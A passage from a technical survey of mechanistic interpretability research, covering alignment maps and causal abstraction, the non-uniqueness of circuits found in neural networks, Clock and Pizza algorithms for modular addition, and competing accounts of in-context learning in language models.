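|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | True, since every text is a finite string of tokens |
| No two inputs put a layer into the same state | Holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding |
| In every layer, each output has some state that produces it | Can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice |
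| The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Depends on the network and the task |

The second assumption means that a layer's state identifies the input, so a map can give that state any label that depends on the input, including the value of S. The swap is harder because combining S from one input with everything else from another usually gives a combination that no input produces. The map can translate this combination into any unused state, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused states, because there are only countably many combinations but uncountably many states that produce a given output.

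In the swap from (4, 5, 6) to (1, 2, 3), such a map would add 9 and 3 itself and find a state that makes the network output 12. The network would only produce the output for that state. The same method would also support the account that the network first computes a − 7b and then adds 8b and c.

### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. They first tested a network with three layers of 16 units on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, accuracy for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two comparisons are no longer separately available there. With a non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer indicated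 where the network keeps the comparisons. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

An algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the non-linear map was too small for this algorithm. When they trained the map on 1.28 million examples, its accuracy never exceeded 55%, even on those examples, but when they used only 1,000, it memorised them and exceeded 99%.

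They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size.

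The theorem does not cover these random models, because they don't solve the task. The experiment therefore shows that a map can supply an ability the network lacks. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

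These scores came from sentences that the map had not seen in training, so ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem. Accuracy was low in a further experiment where the test sentences contained only new names. The map had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order.

Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A sufficiently complex probe can memorise the answers, and there was never agreement on how complex a probe should be. One remedy from that debate is to test the method on a control where success would be meaningless, such as a network with random weights in the case of alignment maps. By this standard, the linear maps did much better than the non-linear ones, but they sometimes scored higher than the language model itself, so they may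 also have learned part of the task.

### An older argument about rocks

On a simple view that philosophers had already debated, a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that they occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this view makes claims of implementation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. Someone could label the first "2", the second "plus 3" and the third "5", and say that the rock had added 2 and 3.

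The usual reply is that the mapping must also correctly predict what would have happened in other circumstances. The rock fails this requirement because no one can put it into a state labelled "plus 4" and get one labelled "6". David Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and stand in the same causal relations. Geiger and colleagues see causal abstraction as a more exact version of this approach. They describe the 2025 theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because its mappings do correctly predict the results of interventions.

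The theorem also affects Egan's condition for saying that a system adds, which is that some mapping from its states to numbers gets the causal relations right. This is still a real requirement if the theorist decides beforehand which numbers the inputs and outputs stand for, as the theorem also assumes. But the existence of some mapping is no longer evidence that the system computes a particular intermediate value, such as a running total.

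### Which maps should count

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network as redescribed by some map in the class. They are inclined to accept this as an analysis of implementation even if the class contains every invertible map. On the theory of causation they adopt, a causal explanation shows how to control a system and what would happen if things were different, and a redescription through any invertible map does this. They do not think, however, that every true claim of implementation explains much.

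Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit for hierarchical equality. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches and, directly from all four objects, the final answer. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches, but that follows from the other two results, so a map can describe the circuit as comparing each pair and then comparing the results. Under this description, an experimenter who wants the circuit to behave as if the first pair differed has to fix the first result and also rewire the part that computes the final answer, so that it outputs the opposite of whether the second pair matches. Many people would say that this circuit uses a different algorithm from the one described, and Geiger and colleagues attribute that reaction to a sense of what makes a good explanation.

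In their view, a good explanation should help predict what the system will do in new situations. This matters because researchers see only a sample of a network's behaviour, may want to know how it will behave after further training, and often can't say exactly what a task includes. For example, if a child does hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same ability should extend to arrows pointing up and down. Similarly, a variable in a network that stands for "same" should take the right value for objects that weren't used to find it. There is no reason to expect this from a map that relies on states foreign to how the network works.

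Linear maps are partly justified because each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information that is linearly encoded. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and others (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

The argument from control is less convincing. An unrestricted map lets an experimenter control a random network, but only because the map already contains the algorithm's answers. Someone with a list of which states produce which names could control the network equally well without mentioning an algorithm. Requiring the map to generalise is more useful, since it excludes the map that scored 100% on random models but failed on new names. Geiger and colleagues also find some reassurance in the failure of reversible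 networks to learn the required maps, but those networks failed only for the algorithm that copies the first object.

Real networks also seldom match an algorithm perfectly. Suppose a network computes hierarchical equality correctly except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network better than the simple one and would have higher interchange intervention accuracy, so strictly speaking the network implements the algorithm with the exception. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple algorithm may still explain more, because it may predict better and because it lets us say that the network has misrepresented the pair.

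### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

Restricting the search to linear maps is not a complete solution either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider the false account that a language model chooses a singular or plural verb according to the gender of the subject. A simplified version of their example has two units. The unit n controls the verb, which is singular when n is positive and plural when it is negative. The unit g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can describe the two units as

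z1 = g, z2 = n + g

For "the man", n is 1 and g is −1, so z2 is 0. The experimenter replaces z1 with 1, its value for "the woman", and keeps z2 at 0. Converting back gives n = z2 − z1 = −1, and the model writes "are" instead of "is", as the false account predicts. The map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction divides the inputs into two groups, another controls the output, and the groups are tight and far enough apart. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions, which matters for attempts to solve the problem by narrowing the class of allowed maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines representations using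 linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. This limit would prevent a map from greatly amplifying a weak signal, but it still allows rotations, since they don't change a vector's length.

Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, Sutter and colleagues found the feature linking gender to verb number in the language model Pythia-1B, though nobody would have proposed that feature as a real mechanism. They also tested a mechanism that researchers had proposed, in which a model represents the carry in addition as a variable. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one from the units column. If a model represents the carry, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but Sutter and colleagues seemed to find it with the more flexible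 maps.

Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two-dimensional subspace the map had identified. This lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. Nearly half of randomly chosen two-digit sums involve a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model depended on this variable. The result is strong but not conclusive evidence, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

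They also moved the model's state to many points in the subspace and recorded the outputs. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the carry, both groups of sums lay in a region where the output did not change, and the direction that separated the groups was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. A researcher can therefore check whether the inputs already lie where the account implies, which interchange intervention accuracy does not measure.

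### What an account has to specify

An account that names no internal state, such as "the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1", needs no map, so these results don't affect it. Most functional accounts of language models also include a claim about internal states, for example that something inside the model represents whether the subject is singular or plural. If any map is allowed and the assumptions of the 2025 theorem hold, something in the model will always fit that description, so the claim can't fail. The account's empirical content about the model's internals therefore depends on which maps its author would accept.

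The author can restrict the maps without naming a location. For instance, the author could require that a linear map found with one set of nouns also work with another, and leave open which layer and heads are involved. A functional account can therefore rule out some realisations without specifying a particular one.

The same requirement applies to those who think an account is incomplete until someone finds the mechanism: a high interchange intervention accuracy completes the explanation only if the map between the account and the network could have failed to produce it. Even then, several algorithms may align with the same network.

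How strongly a passed test supports a candidate mechanism depends on which maps are allowed. If the map is unrestricted, every rival passes too, so passing doesn't make the candidate more probable. If the map must be linear and also work on new names, fewer rivals should pass. Researchers can estimate how many by running the same search on random networks and with algorithms they know to be false.

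## How many mechanisms fit the same behaviour?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameter values fits the data. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence under stated criteria. If the mechanisms proposed for neural networks are not identifiable, an author who proposes only one has chosen it from several that fit equally well.

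### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute logical functions of two inputs, such as AND, OR and exclusive-or. The networks were so small that a computer could search almost exhaustively through their possible explanations. An explanation had to state which logic gates a network used as intermediate steps and which units carried them out.

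The researchers searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, a program tried subsets of the network's units and connections with everything else deleted, and kept the circuits that still gave the right output for every input. It then looked for logic gates that each unit in a circuit could be computing, given a cut-off that divided the unit's activations into 0s and 1s. In the algorithm-first search, the program started from formulas for the function and looked for units that matched the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. The researchers counted only candidates with perfect scores.

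Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes exclusive-or. The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. For the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two formulas. Both aligned perfectly with the network, and there were 159 ways to align them.

Increasing the number of units per hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the program skipped any circuit that included more than 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

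Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations for each, although the decline stopped at about four functions. Noise in the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

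Many of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In one exclusive-or network, a unit in the first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both are 1. With a cut-off of −0.003 the unit computes "not both", and with a cut-off of 0.321 it computes "neither". Both readings are correct, but one description, "its activation falls as more inputs are 1", covers both. They count as competing explanations only because the search requires every unit to be a logic gate. Of the four formulas that aligned perfectly with this network, two use the same pair of units and differ only in which activations they label 1.

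Two circuits differ in more than their labels if they are made of different units and each can compute the function with the rest of the network deleted. But deleting the rest of the network shows only what each circuit can do alone, and the intact network may use both at once.

### Different circuits in one language model

A language model has far too many subsets of connections to list, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for one circuit that completes sentences like the one about Ann, Ben and the mango with the right name. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections.

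Researchers found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. When they repeated the search 20 times, the resulting circuits used 7,382 different connections between them, and only 11 appeared in all 20.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way a transformer's parts add their contributions to a running total. Suppose ten parts each add 1 to the score of the right name, and the model chooses that name if the total is at least 4. Any four of the parts are then enough, and there are 210 ways to choose them. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a large model will contain circuits that overlap very little and still give the same answers.

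The small overlap may still be important. The 11 shared connections alone achieved more than 90% accuracy. Three connections achieved 86.7%. They form a path from the input through the first layer to an attention head near the end of the model, and then to the output. Deleting all three from the full model reduced its accuracy from 100% to about 31%.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these connections are not essential. Deleting any one of them leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, and when they divided the sentences by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each order that used none of the three. This rules out a single necessary circuit, but a small common part may still produce most of the behaviour in ordinary use, with largely interchangeable connections around it.

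### Are the different circuits interchangeable?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different connections also compute differently. In their task, a model reads five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. Induction heads do this kind of copying. The researchers drew the words from four bands, grouped by frequency in the training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. Rare and common words might need different circuits, even though the copying rule is the same.

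The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and extracted three circuits per model in each condition, 75 in total. The extraction algorithm tests a model's connections one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value from a prompt in which the repeated words are random, and removes the connection from the circuit if the output barely changes.

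In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same band shared only slightly more, 38.5%, so most of the variation came from the extraction and not from word frequency.

To see what the differences did, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. If the added connections were specific to that band, they should have helped mainly there. In the largest model, however, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the average benefit on other bands was 81% to 97% of the benefit on their own band. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly in every model except the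 smallest.

This result would mean little if the method could not detect different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate deletion experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models built to contain them.

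The copying circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words contain more connections. When they repeated the study with subject-verb agreement, band-specific connections again helped on all bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

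The results favour a single copying mechanism from which the algorithm extracts different subsets. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head had connections that appeared in every condition. Heads with this pattern also had stronger K-composition links to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. A behavioural score doesn't provide this kind of evidence about how the heads work. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether the models also contain several independent pathways for copying.

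### Alternatives are commoner when the model is unsure

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined small groups of units on questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but a model has to identify Simba first. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and replaced their activations with those recorded on a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

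The study used three language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In 28 of 32 question-model pairs, the replacement made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, while replacing 12 random units never did.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 units. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four units in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the answer.

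Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the intermediate one. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where this margin was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases where it was larger.

This pattern could arise simply because the effects of the units roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 units lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four units will change the answer, and 12 units contain three separate groups of four. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven units, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends partly on the size of the margin, even if the mechanism is the same. The evidence is also preliminary, since there were few questions and Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

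Another experiment shows how a group of units can look more meaningful than it is. Yavuz switched off 12 selected units in a smaller model while it answered questions about capital cities. This lowered the margin by 27%, while switching off random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

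### Two ways to add on a circle

Networks trained on the same task can also learn different mechanisms. The best-studied case is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a clock face that number is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer had learned addition modulo 113. It places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number. It then adds the angles of the two inputs using standard identities:

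cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. The network does this on several circles at once, with different values of k, and adds up the scores.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock algorithm. They trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found a different algorithm in a network with constant attention, meaning that its heads do not adjust how much they draw on each position. The Clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which a transformer can do with ordinary attention but not easily without it. The constant-attention network instead takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

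midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint from the centre depends on the sum, apart from a possible reversal, and its distance depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the network in effect works out which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

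On an ordinary clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1, the two algorithms give the correct answer these scores:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on 1 + 7 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so it can't be used to distinguish the two sums. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left and 91.4% with three.

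Two networks that add correctly using different algorithms give the same answers but score the possible answers differently. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with the Pizza and Clock formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

The evidence therefore favoured one of the two algorithms for this network. It also ruled out a single algorithm for all such networks, since some transformers with a very similar design do not add in the way Nanda and colleagues described. Zhong and colleagues also found that the algorithm switched sharply as they varied the networks' width and attention strength, and that some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

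### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza both implement the same abstract algorithm. The proposed algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

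This works because 91 is 7 × 13. But 59 and 113 are prime, so a network that adds modulo 59 or 113 can't divide the problem this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that such a network uses an approximate version of this division, in which each unit's response to a number follows a wave. With modulus 7, for example, the wave cos(2π · 3x/7) is positive only when x is 0, 2 or 5, and the wave cos(2πx/7) is positive only when x is 0, 1 or 6. Only 0 is in both sets. The researchers call sets like these approximate cosets.

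In their model, the network's score for an answer c adds up m waves with different frequencies f₁ to f_m, where n is the modulus:

h(c) = cos(2πf₁(c − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πf_m(c − a − b)/n)

At the correct answer every wave equals 1, so the score is m. At other answers the waves partly cancel. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score clearly higher than the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. According to their formula, if the modulus is 113, six randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 95% chance that the correct answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. Nanda and colleagues had found between three and eight frequencies in their networks. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without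 attention, and found that a logarithmic curve fitted the counts well for all three types.

Agreement at a higher level is not always informative, since "both networks add modulo n" is also true of Clock and Pizza. The abstract algorithm is a stronger claim, because it would be false of a network that stored every sum in a table, and it predicts how many frequencies a network will learn. Such claims can still be wrong. Earlier researchers had proposed a single algorithm for networks that do modular addition and networks that combine permutations, but Stander and colleagues found that permutation networks trained under the same conditions worked differently.

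But the abstract algorithm restores uniqueness only by describing what these networks have in common. It leaves out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it can't be used to predict that a Pizza network will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Someone who wants to know how a particular network combines a and b still has to choose between Clock and Pizza, and can do so by examining the network's scores. The discovery of Pizza shows that some networks don't implement the abstract algorithm with Clock, but it isn't evidence against the algorithm itself.

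### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The copying circuits give this reply some support, because deleting any one of the 75 circuits from its model reduced copying accuracy to less than half a percent. Someone who wanted to disable copying could therefore use any of them.

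The reply is weaker if the rival explanations make different predictions about something that matters. Clock and Pizza predict the same answers for a well-trained network, but they differ on which sums it will get wrong once only one circle is left. Similarly, the two hand-built exclusive-or networks give the same outputs on binary inputs but different outputs at (2, 0).

Another reply is that stricter criteria would rule out the competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity, an obvious criterion, still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more unit than a completely different one.

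Requiring a circuit to explain more of the model's behaviour narrows the choice of circuits more effectively. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of another search method, one requiring circuits only to choose the right name and the other requiring them to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The smallest overlap between any two circuits was 6% with the easier requirement and 34% with the harder one. They think the additional shared connections serve the model's output in general rather than this task. If so, the harder requirement narrows the choice partly by changing what the circuit has to explain.

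Lenient scoring has the opposite effect. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in a circuit, including those the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the connections common to all five conditions with and without those extra connections. In the largest model, the lenient method raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, so a circuit missing most of what it needed looked nearly complete.

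Even under the stricter requirement, the searches did not all find the same circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most extractions. They also recommend testing circuits from different conditions on each other's inputs before concluding that the circuits are different mechanisms.

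## Learning from examples in the prompt

When researchers replace one proposed mechanism with another, they may or may not have to revise the functional account that both were meant to implement. In-context learning is a good test case because one functional account has dominated discussion since 2021 while the proposed mechanisms have kept changing.

Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Its weights stay the same while it processes the prompt, and nobody trained it specifically to learn from lists of examples.

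### Averaging over possible tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that the model infers which task the examples come from. It can do so because documents are coherent. A biography goes on being a biography from one sentence to the next, so a model that predicts the next word well has to infer what kind of document it is processing. Xie and colleagues call whatever stays constant through a document its latent concept. For a prompt, the model should then average over the concepts that might have produced it:

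p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is one concept's prediction, and the second is that concept's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the prompt. Suppose there are only two concepts, "name, then nationality", with a prior probability of 0.2, and "name, then occupation", with a prior of 0.8. Suppose also that each example above is nine times as probable under the first concept as under the second, and that the two concepts assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to "Polish".

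| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality concept | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The formula has no terms for heads or layers, and it doesn't require attention. Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset in which every document had a latent concept, then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that carries information forward in a running memory, on it. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and the ability depended on the latent concepts in the training data.

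Prompts put unrelated examples next to each other in a way that ordinary documents rarely do. A biography of Einstein, for instance, would not go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided each example gives more information about the concept than the unusual format obscures. Their proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, so it applies to an ideal model. In their experiments, larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

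*The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning and lists several later versions. None of these interpretations explains how a network with fixed weights could carry out the inference.

### A step of gradient descent inside a layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism for prompts that consist of pairs of numbers. They showed that one attention layer can have the same effect as fitting a small model to the examples by one step of gradient descent.

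Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and let the task be to predict y when x is 3. The small model is y = wx, with w starting at 0. Its loss is half the mean squared error over the N examples:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wx_i − y_i)²

Gradient descent changes w in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount that depends on the step size η. With η = 0.2, the change is

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wx_i − y_i)x_i = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

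The new weight is 1, so the prediction for 3 is 3.

An attention layer can get the same number without any w. Von Oswald and colleagues used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function. The layer multiplies the new x by the x of each example and uses the products to weight the examples' y values:

0.1 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

The two calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order. (In the full construction the layer produces −3 and a later step reverses the sign.)

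The examples lie on the line y = 2x, so the right answer is 6 and one step gets only halfway there. The first layer also subtracts the small model's prediction from each example's y value, so a second layer can take another step. The subtraction turns (1, 2) into (1, 1) and (2, 4) into (2, 2). The second layer adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. A second step of ordinary gradient descent takes w to 1.5 and gives the same prediction.

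Von Oswald and colleagues also checked whether training produces these weights. They trained single linear-attention layers on random regression problems, most of them with ten examples per prompt. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and the average of the two sets performed just as well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, both the trained layer and gradient descent with the old step size did badly.

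This shared failure is good evidence for the mechanism, because ideal inference would not fail in the same way. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner assumes that w has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the y values contain noise with variance 5. Its best estimate of w is Σx_iy_i / (Σx_i² + 5). For the original examples this is 10 / 10 = 1, so it also predicts 3. If the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), the Bayesian estimate is 40 / 25 = 1.6, which gives a prediction of 4.8, while one step of gradient descent gives a weight of 4 and a prediction of 12. Gradient descent with a fixed step therefore at best approximates Bayesian inference, and the two can differ widely when the inputs are large.

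Trained networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, so von Oswald and colleagues adopted that variant as their proposed mechanism. The match was looser with ordinary softmax attention. The researchers expected their results to explain only part of in-context learning, and wrote that gradient descent "may be one of many possible methods", a qualification missing from the paper's title.

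### Objections from pretrained models

The networks in these experiments were trained only on regression problems in the same format as the test problems. Language models are trained on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples is a by-product. For this reason, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that ordinary pretraining produces weights that can carry out gradient descent on regression problems, though they accept that such weights exist.

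Their first argument is about the weights. In a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices zero. The actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues require only that certain products of matrices match their construction. A network that stored x and y along rotated directions could compute the same thing with hardly any zeros.

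The order of the examples provides a better argument against the gradient descent account. Gradient descent in this form averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably. They varied much less when the model was fine-tuned on the same examples, even with methods that process examples in sequence.

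Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's outputs on four datasets after either putting examples in its prompt or fine-tuning it on them. Prompting usually gave higher accuracy. On news classification, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and fine-tuning on 512 gave only 69%. The ten most probable next tokens also overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

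These results are strong evidence against other researchers' claim that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are less relevant to the construction, which concerns a small model inside the large one. Nobody knows where such a model would be, and Shen and colleagues could test only two guesses, each a single matrix in one layer. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

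Sensitivity to the order of examples does not refute Xie and colleagues' version of the Bayesian account. Under their assumptions, each example affects the probability of the next, so order can matter, and the networks they trained were also sensitive to it. There is also some evidence that the Bayesian account holds where the gradient descent account does not. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and others found that small transformers behaved like gradient descent on regression problems, while larger ones behaved like the optimal estimator. Von Oswald and colleagues argue instead that larger transformers use gradient descent on transformed data.

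### Induction heads and function vectors

Researchers who directly examined language models proposed a different mechanism, in which induction heads copy repeated tokens. Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gain grew when induction heads appeared during training, and it shrank when the researchers disabled those heads in small models.

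Olsson and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the measure. Disabling most other heads increased the gain, because the damage made ordinary prediction worse and left more tokens that the context could help predict.

Induction heads and gradient descent can be compatible explanations. Suppose each token has its own direction, so that the dot product of two tokens is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The linear-attention sum then includes only the y values that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which are the values an induction head copies. In two-layer networks that received x and y as separate tokens, von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that the first layer combined each pair before the second took a gradient step. The first layer of an induction circuit does something similar.

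In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about results from linear attention. They trained one-layer networks to copy the preceding token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. Softmax attention jumped to the copying pattern once there were about 300 training sequences, whereas linear attention approached it gradually. Their theory treats training as Bayesian inference about which attention pattern fits the data. They do not claim that the trained network reasons about its prompt in a Bayesian way.

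Strict copying can't explain the answer "Polish", since that word doesn't appear in the prompt. In 2023, two groups of researchers proposed that certain heads carry a function vector, a pattern of activation that encodes the task. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, insert the average in place of the head's output, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

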